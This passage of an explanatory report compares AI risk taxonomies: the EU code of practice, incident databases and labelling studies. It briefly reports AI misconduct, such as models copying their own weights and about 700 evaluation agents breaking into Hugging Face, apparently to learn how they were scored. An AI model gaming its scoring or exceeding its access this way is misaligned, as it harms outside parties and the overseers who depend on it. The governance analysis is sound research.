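The code defines a source of systemic risk in almost the same words as the ISO vocabulary. Capabilities are what a model can do, while propensities are what it tends to do. For example, a model may be very good at deceiving people but rarely do it. The distinction is useful because more training might correct a bad tendency, whereas a dangerous ability may require limits on who can use the model.

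Google DeepMind's categories of misuse and misalignment both appear among the code's sources of risk, but in different lists. The code classifies misalignment as a propensity and malicious actors as part of the context.

The code doesn't separate harms from sources perfectly. Its examples for the five types of risk include false content and concentration of power, which usually come before the harm. Its list of capabilities includes any that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". A company has to know about that harm before it can recognise the capability, so it can't use the entry to discover the harm.

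Competition between developers isn't in any of the code's three lists of sources, though the lists are explicitly non-exhaustive. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that signatories and the AI Office met in July 2026 and discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which a company can use to justify advancing its own models when competitors may be deploying unsafe ones. The AI Office said companies should rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. This limits how each company responds to one structural pressure, competition, but doesn't limit the competition itself.

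### The four specified risks

None of the four risks that every signatory must assess is purely a harm:

- *CBRN risks* are mixed. The heading names the means of attack, but those means also imply particular injuries, such as poisoning or infection. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, so it doesn't depend on anyone's intent.
- *Loss of control* is closer to a source. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition lists what might lead to this, including misalignment, deception and self-replication, but doesn't mention any victims.
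- *Cyber offence* is also closer to a source. The definition is about how a model helps attackers, for instance by finding security holes automatically. It mentions critical infrastructure as a target but not what happens to people when the power goes out.
- *Harmful manipulation* is mixed, and the closest of the four to a harm. It covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", which already wrongs the people affected. The definition adds the methods, such as personalised targeting, and the possible damage to democracy and fundamental rights.

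In the chain from source to harm, the four risks are mostly hazards. This makes them awkward in a taxonomy but convenient for a company that has to test a model before anyone has been hurt. A laboratory can measure whether a model finds security holes, but not how many hospitals will close as a result. The code also requires companies to set measurable limits for each of the four, defined by the model's capabilities, which would be hard for a heading such as "risks to society as a whole".

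The EU code puts manipulation by a misaligned model under the same heading as manipulation by a propagandist, whereas Google's 2026 framework places manipulation under misuse.

### Harmful manipulation, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually persuasive and wants to release it in Europe. The code takes it through these steps:

1. *Identification.* Harmful manipulation goes on the company's list automatically because it is one of the four specified risks. The company doesn't have to look it up among the five types of risk or show that it is systemic.
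2. *Scenarios.* The company describes how the manipulation could happen. For example, a foreign government might run thousands of accounts that chat with voters for weeks before an election. The lists of sources are useful here. They would prompt the company to consider the model's ability to persuade, its tendency to deceive, its access to social media tools and the number of people it could reach.
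3. *Analysis.* The company gathers outside evidence, such as interviews or records of past incidents, and tests the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The first three of these match the lists of sources. It then models the pathways to harm and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities and damage in euros.
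4. *Acceptance.* The company compares the model with tiers that it has defined in advance in terms of capabilities. One tier might be a model that can plan and run an entire influence campaign without human help. There must be at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and the company has to leave a safety margin in case the model improves or its safeguards fail.
5. *Mitigation.* If the risk isn't acceptable, the company can't go ahead as planned. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict access to vetted users or withhold the model, and then it assesses the risk again.
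6. *Reporting.* Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. After release, the company keeps watching how people use the model.

The formal list of harms is not used to assess manipulation. The company does consider harm in the third step, when it has to estimate severity. This is probably the hardest estimate, because there is no agreed way to express the harm from a distorted election in euros. In the fourth step, the company can base its decision mostly on a source, the model's ability to persuade.

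After a serious incident, the order reverses, and the deadline for a company's first report depends mainly on the harm: 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The one exception is the 5-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, which is a hazard rather than a harm and includes a model copying its own weights out of the company.

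The first report has to describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events as far as the company knows them. The root cause analysis can follow up to 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The code sets no specific deadline for reporting a manipulated election. The company would have to decide whether the manipulation broke a law that protects fundamental rights, and it might not discover the manipulation until long after the vote.

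### Risks outside the four

For everything else, a company starts from the five types of risk and lists the risks its model could pose under each. It then looks at the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. A systemic risk must meet all three conditions in the AI Act's definition. The company also considers other features, such as speed or irreversibility.

A model that employers use to screen job applicants might mark down one ethnic group. Companies must draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, so this risk goes on the first list. The code also lists "discriminatory bias" as a propensity. If thousands of employers use the model, the effect on the market could be significant and widespread. But the risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Older and smaller models discriminate too, so the company could argue that the risk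 fails this test and drop it.

If the company keeps the risk on its list, it must follow the same steps as for manipulation, except that it can use other criteria if capability tiers aren't suitable. If it drops the risk, it must still describe its identification process to the AI Office. Signatories must therefore look for these risks, but the result depends heavily on their own judgement.

The code thus starts with harms and then filters them by source. It can exclude a serious and common harm because ordinary models also cause it. This makes some sense for a law about the most advanced models, but it matters a great deal to people whose main concern is discrimination.

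### The dispute over fundamental rights

The objections began with the first draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that the draft focused on theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood rather than on current risks to rights for which there was evidence (CDT, 2024).

The third draft, in March 2025, went further in the direction CDT opposed. It moved discrimination from the compulsory list to a list of optional risks, which also included privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic processes, as Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) note in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Caroli had helped write the AI Act, and the other two were members of the group working on the code. CDT's joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), also objected to making protections for children and fundamental rights voluntary.

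Part of the disagreement was about what the AI Act means. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and that the Act treats risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. On this reading, a biased model used by millions of people is a systemic risk even if a much weaker model would be just as biased. The chairs disagreed, writing in their statement on the final text that the "core component" of the definition is that the risk is specific to capabilities at the frontier.

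CDT also argued on the drafters' own terms, citing research which found that larger language models can be more prejudiced against African American English, even though they understand the dialect better. If so, some discrimination increases with capability. But this is one line of research on one dialect, and the study is from 2024, so someone would have to repeat it on current models.

The drafters' other reply, which CDT quotes from the third draft, was that these risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They mentioned the EU's data protection law and its rules for digital services and markets. CDT's answer is that most of these rules apply to somebody else:

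- The AI Act's main protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems. The maker of a hiring program has to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the program's design or by giving users technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, there may be little it can do.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
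- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", and it doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.
- Data protection law can apply to a model, but regulators have to decide case by case whether it does.

The chairs seem to have the better argument about the definition, since a risk has to be specific to advanced capabilities before its effect on rights can make it systemic. CDT has the better argument about the other laws, and a later delay has strengthened it. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, so one of the main alternatives the drafters pointed to is missing until then.

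The final text gave the critics part of what they wanted. It no longer calls the other risks optional, and it names fundamental rights as one of the five types that companies have to consider. The third draft required risk tiers only for the four selected risks, while the final text requires tiers or other suitable criteria for every systemic risk that companies identify. But discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, and the test of advanced capabilities remained.

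The Commission's later announcements don't make clear how strictly it will apply that test. Xinhua's report of the Commission's July 2026 announcement lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, along with cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. This suggests that the Commission doesn't regard fundamental rights as optional, but a company can't determine from one sentence in a news report when a biased model counts as a systemic risk.

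### Other lists for governments

Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs who drafted the code, also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which sorts risks mostly by source, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. An AI-assisted cyberattack is malicious use, and loss of control is a malfunction. Manipulation could fall under any of the three, since a propagandist might order it, a model might do it unprompted, or chatbots might gradually shape what a whole society believes.

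The EU code and the international report also use "systemic" differently. In the EU code, every risk a company must manage is systemic, including a single terrorist's use of a model to make a pathogen. In the international report, systemic risks are one of three groups and come from the widespread use of AI across society. CDT notes that the report's 2025 edition counted risks to privacy and the environment as systemic, yet neither is among the EU code's four systemic risks.

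MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a larger, ongoing comparison of official documents. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mapped over 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents. They classified each document's coverage by risk, using MIT's domains, and by features such as industry sector and stage of development. The documents come from AGORA, a Georgetown collection that also separates something like the two axes, with its own headings for "risk factors" and "harms".

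A document can count as covering a harm in such a mapping without requiring anyone to act on it. The EU code mentions discrimination, privacy, the environment and the welfare of animals or other non-humans, so a reviewer could reasonably mark it as covering all of them, but there are only four risks that a company signing the code must always assess. To learn how well governments protect people from a particular harm, researchers would also have to record whether each document requires someone to act on that harm, and under what conditions.

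## Incident databases: classifying events that have happened

Incident databases classify harm after it happens, unlike the EU's code, which makes companies classify it beforehand. The best known is the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. People send in news stories and other public reports, and editors give each new event a number. The database's numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026.

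The editors of the AI Incident Database include any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. A self-driving car that runs a red light without hitting anyone therefore counts. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain that it can be hard to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. For example, a discriminatory algorithm in the Netherlands contributed to false fraud accusations against families who received childcare benefits. The database has one entry for the whole scandal, although each family could have had its own, so the number of incidents doesn't show how many people were harmed.

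Other groups add most of the labels. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three entries:

- The taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies harms.
- Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) classifies technical causes.
- The MIT entry contains both of the AI Risk Repository's taxonomies, the causal one and the one for domains.

### One crash under three taxonomies

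On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. It was the first day of a passenger trial. Nobody on board was hurt. The city suspended the service and listed the cause as unknown. This crash is in the database, and it shows how much each taxonomy requires an annotator to know. (The labels suggested here are an illustration, not the database's own.)

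The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists the four elements of CSET's definition of AI harm: an entity that experienced harm, a harm event or harm issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Two annotators classify each incident independently, separating tangible harm, such as an injury or damaged property, from intangible harm, such as a violation of someone's rights.

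Damage to the bus or the wall would be tangible harm. But the annotators would also have to decide whether the AI's behaviour led to it, so even a taxonomy of harms requires judging causes. Some incidents in the database don't meet CSET's definition. The annotators recorded unequal treatment by race in 43 incidents, of which 37 met the definition.

GMF annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure led to the harm. News reports often lack these details, so the annotators mark each answer "known" if it is almost certain or "potential" if it is only probable, and attach the text that supports it. The bus's goal, autonomous driving, would be "known", but its technical failure would be "potential" at best because the investigators hadn't found it yet.

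The counts in the AI Incident Database's *GMF* entry suggest which causes annotators have to guess. The most common known failure is "generalization failure" (68 incidents), meaning that a system couldn't cope with conditions unlike those it was trained on. The most common potential failure is "limited dataset" (26 incidents), which is not among the five most common known failures. An outsider can see that a car misread an unusual road, but usually has to guess what its training data lacked.

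GMF is also of little use when the technology works. A deepfake that fools voters, for example, may involve no technical failure. Paeth and colleagues conclude that annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents, so classifying their causes requires other taxonomies.

MIT's labels are the easiest to assign. A reasonable coder would classify the bus crash as caused by AI, unintentional and after deployment, under "lack of capability or robustness". These labels would be the same whether the fault was in a sensor, a map or the training data, so even if they are all correct, the operator can't use them to work out what to repair.

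### The MIT Incident Tracker

People can't easily keep up with the growing number of reports, so a language model assigns the MIT labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original tool, which first prompted Anthropic's Claude to summarise each incident, identify the harms, and choose a domain, a subdomain and the causal labels. A separate prompt had Claude rate how severe the harms were. It left out the commentary in the original reports because that commentary had contributed to wrong ratings.

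MIT's domains are types of risk and lack categories for physical harm, financial loss and damage to property. Mylius therefore had to add the harm ratings, using a new scale with ten categories based on CSET's taxonomy. The missing categories support the objection from Gipiškis and colleagues that MIT's second taxonomy isn't really a list of harms.

The resulting MIT AI Incident Tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The database passed that number in July 2026, so the latest figures are probably from that summer or later. Two earlier sets are available for comparison, one in the AI Incident Database's *MIT* entry and one in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*. All three are undated, so the dates here are estimates based on the number of incidents:

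| | About spring 2025 (988 incidents) | About late 2025 (roughly 1,200) | Mid-2026 or later (1,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 42% | 51% | About half |
| Before deployment | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 29% | 35% | Largest domain |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 22% | Second largest |

Most of the malicious incidents are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. In the late-2025 figures, malicious actors accounted for 57 percent of incidents from 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents that were intentional and the share caused mainly by humans both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. It also reports that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of all incidents.

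Misuse has probably grown, since convincing fakes have become much easier to make. But the percentages also depend on what people report and what the database's editors look for. Atherton (2026), one of the editors, describes in *AI Incident Roundup* how reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led to a search of older local news for similar cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, nearly all of them political fakes. One editor's search therefore supplied about a tenth of that quarter's entries, and Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

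The labels for entity and intent also need care. In the spring 2025 figures, 416 incidents were intentional, but only 281 had a human as the main cause and 8 had "other", so at least 127 must have been labelled as intentionally caused by AI. In the AI Risk Repository, that combination is the nearest equivalent to misalignment. In the tracker, searching by entity and intent alone will return mostly incidents of other kinds. The system safety domain had 261 incidents, and 253 of them were about lack of capability or robustness, so at most 8 can have been filed under AI pursuing its own goals. The most likely explanation is that the language model often named the AI as the cause of a deepfake or scam that a person had ordered.

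### RiskNet's 54,386 incidents

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection that uses software to find the incidents as well. It started with about 683 million news records, mainly in English and Chinese. Zhang, Ye and colleagues filtered these by keyword and used a language model to pick out reports of specific events. Another program then grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents, roughly 30 times as many as the AI Incident Database has.

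The true number of separate events is probably lower. In a test, the program split reports of 351 known incidents into 476 groups. If it over-split all the reports at the same rate, RiskNet would contain about 40,000 incidents. The researchers chose a cautious method because a looser one had merged more than 260,000 reports into a single group.

Each incident has labels for entity, intent and timing, as well as a risk level from the EU's AI Act and one or more of MIT's domains. Allowing several domains improves on the AI Risk Repository, where coders had to choose one.

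RiskNet and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* use nearly the same subdomains but show different patterns of misuse. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 18 percent of RiskNet's labels, ahead of fraud at 12 percent. In the MIT tracker, fraud and targeted attacks dominate the malicious incidents of recent years, and very few are cyberattacks. Part of the reason may be that about two thirds of RiskNet's event reports come from a commercial collection of negative news about AI in China. The language models that assigned the labels also differ. Neither collection is a random sample of the harm that AI does, so RiskNet's larger size alone is not a reason to prefer its percentages.

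### What developers, researchers and Reddit users notice

Incident records can still reveal risks that other lists leave out. Rao and colleagues compared these records with the risks developers name in "model cards", the short descriptions that accompany AI models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. They collected 461,181 cards in July 2024, but only 64,116 had a section on risks, and developers had left the standard template unfilled in most of those.

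For four of MIT's seven domains, Rao and colleagues report these shares:

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | About 1% | 18% | 4% |

Most of the developers' entries concerned discrimination and toxicity (44 percent) or failures of the system itself (37 percent). Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook misuse. The evidence is much stronger for developers than for researchers, since 17 percent is close to 22 percent.

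The developers' figures also have a weakness, because Rao and colleagues counted every mention of a risk, including copies, and 96 percent of the risk sections were exact duplicates. A warning about bias that thousands of people copied from one popular model therefore counts thousands of times. The main finding probably still holds, since developers who copy a model card without adding anything about misuse have not thought much about misuse either.

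Some developers did come close. One warned, in the card for a text-to-video model, that it "outputs realistic faces". This is a capability, and readers have to work out that it could be used for fraud, political fakes or sexual images. In the EU code's terms, the developer listed a source of risk but no harm.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, tried to learn about harms from the people who experience them. They had a language model search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for posts about harm from AI. It picked out 575,000, but in a check of 100 posts, about 30 percent of those it had picked out were not about AI harm. The model then extracted short descriptions from the posts, merged similar ones and arranged the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

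The researchers compared the Reddit taxonomy with MIT's 24 subdomains. It fully covers 13, partly covers 8 and misses 3, including AI welfare and the concentration of power. It includes cyberattacks but not weapons development. None of its 47 subcategories is about competition between AI developers. This gap is expected in posts about everyday life, because someone who loses files to a faulty AI agent cannot tell whether the company rushed because of a rival's launch date.

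Reddit users also described harms that have no entry of their own in MIT's list. Delivery drivers complained about pay set by unpredictable algorithms, and other users grieved when a company changed or discontinued their AI companion. An incident database would probably miss most of this grief because newspapers don't report individual cases.

The Reddit taxonomy mixes harms and sources as much as the experts' lists do. "Psychological Distress and Emotional Harm" is a harm, while "Autonomous Agent, Tool Execution and Digital Actuation Risks" describes what goes wrong in a system. This suggests that taxonomies naturally mix the two when nobody imposes a sorting principle. The evidence is weak, though, because the sorting was done by a language model that was presumably trained on many experts' lists.

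### Are causes harder to agree on than harms?

There is surprisingly little evidence for the expectation that reviewers agree less about causes than about harms, and it is mixed.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified the same 10 incidents. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, which the team used to test eight language models. Before the discussion, the experts' agreement on severity of harm was only 0.31, measured by Cohen's kappa weighted so that a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. On the causal labels (entity, intent and timing), all eight models matched the final labels clearly more often than the two experts had matched each other. The team concluded that these labels were the easiest for the models.

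This looks like evidence that causes are easier, but it isn't a fair comparison:

- The team measured agreement on causes as the share of identical labels, with no correction for chance. Almost every incident happens after deployment, so a reviewer could get nearly all the timing labels right without reading the reports.
- The severity score measures how bad a harm was, which is harder to judge than what kind of harm it was.
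- The models could only beat the experts comfortably if the experts had disagreed with each other fairly often about causes.

RiskNet doesn't settle the question either. Two experts reviewed the labels for 2,285 incidents and reached a kappa of 0.74, which is good, but Zhang and colleagues report only one figure for all the labels together. The experts also started from labels suggested by a language model, which probably raised their agreement. The model that labelled the full collection was right about entity in 80 percent of test cases, intent in 78 percent and timing in 94 percent. Its poor score on a measure that gives more weight to rare labels suggests it seldom recognised the few incidents from before deployment.

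The Reddit study offers a more direct comparison. Its researchers checked six kinds of label, and the two reviewers agreed least about who had been using the AI. The language model got this right in only 67 percent of cases, compared with 80 to 100 percent for the other labels, which included who was affected and how serious the author thought the harm was. This fits the expectation, but two of the more accurate labels, the type of data and the AI capability involved, were also about possible causes.

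The difficulty of classifying an incident probably depends more on how specific a label is than on whether it describes a cause or a harm. Reviewers can easily agree that a scammer acted on purpose, but they have trouble agreeing on what was missing from a training set. Among harms, they can confirm a broken leg, but Paeth and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to know whether an intangible harm occurred.

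Companies could fill some of the gaps, since they know far more than journalists about their own systems. But even they may not know what happened if nobody kept the logs or if a customer had altered the system. Paeth and colleagues add that a causal claim is also a claim about what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe.

### Three incidents in one table

Three recent cases show how these problems affect the earlier schemes.

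In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The suit alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot and that the company had designed its product without adequate protection for children.

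In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam. According to the AI Incident Database, the group allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least US$28 million.

The labels below are an interpretation and don't come from any of the databases. An asterisk marks a doubtful label:

| Scheme | Break-in at Hugging Face | Death of a teenager | Voice-cloning fraud |
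|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's six areas (2021) | None* | Human-Computer Interaction Harms* | Malicious Uses |
| Google DeepMind's four areas (2025) | Misalignment* | Misalignment* | Misuse |
| MIT: entity | AI | AI* | Human |
| MIT: intent | Intentional | Unintentional* | Intentional |
| MIT: timing | Before deployment* | After deployment | After deployment |
| MIT: subdomain | AI pursuing its own goals* | Overreliance and unsafe use* | Fraud and manipulation |

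None of DeepMind's six areas fits the break-in well. Malicious Uses comes closest, but it requires a person who wants to do harm, and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Information Hazards could cover any private data the agents saw, but not the break-in itself.

The case fits misalignment, one of Google DeepMind's four areas, because the agents pursued something that OpenAI had not intended. Although removing any one of the 700 agents would have changed little, as in a structural risk, the case fails the test for that area because a single company ran them all and could have stopped the attack by containing them properly.

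The timing is doubtful. MIT counts a system as deployed once end users, and not just its developers, are using it. An evaluation normally comes before that, but a coder could reasonably choose "after deployment" if customers were already using the same models. An incident coded "before deployment" can still harm outsiders.

The subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals explicitly includes systems that game their scoring, which seems to be roughly what happened. But the attack also involved dangerous capabilities and many agents acting together, which each have their own subdomain.

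The teenager's death belongs under Human-Computer Interaction Harms if the main problem was the boy's attachment to something that seemed human. If the main problem was a particular answer it gave him, Information Hazards would fit better for a true answer and Misinformation Harms for a false one.

Google DeepMind's division depends on why the chatbot behaved as it did. If training taught it to keep users talking regardless of the consequences, the case counts as misalignment. If it would have responded well to a child in crisis but had no way of knowing it was talking to one, the case counts as a mistake. A news report can't establish which it was, and a complaint contains only one side's account.

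MIT's coders follow the wording of their source, so the labels for entity and intent depend on the document. A story about a chatbot that drew a boy into dependence suggests "AI, unintentional". A complaint about a company's design decisions suggests "human", and also "intentional" if the company expected them to harm children and went ahead anyway.

MIT's overreliance subdomain covers emotional dependence on AI and inappropriate relationships with it. The toxic content subdomain covers harmful advice and encouragement, so it would fit better if the coder thought the conversations themselves caused the harm.

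It is also unclear whether this counts as an AI harm under CSET's definition, which requires a direct link between the chatbot's behaviour and the death. Nobody can know for certain what the boy would have done without the chatbot.

The fraud case is the easiest to label, because the group's intent is obvious from what it allegedly did. The only real difficulty is that DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy was written for language models, and the group used voice-changing software. The taxonomy's entry for fraud and impersonation still describes the case well. GMF would add little, since the software apparently worked as intended.

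The table does not show that one case involves a death and another involves the savings of thousands of people. The tracker's harm scale would record the first as physical harm and the second as financial loss. The break-in is harder to rate because its severity depends on what the agents saw or damaged. A coder would need information from Hugging Face or OpenAI to judge that.
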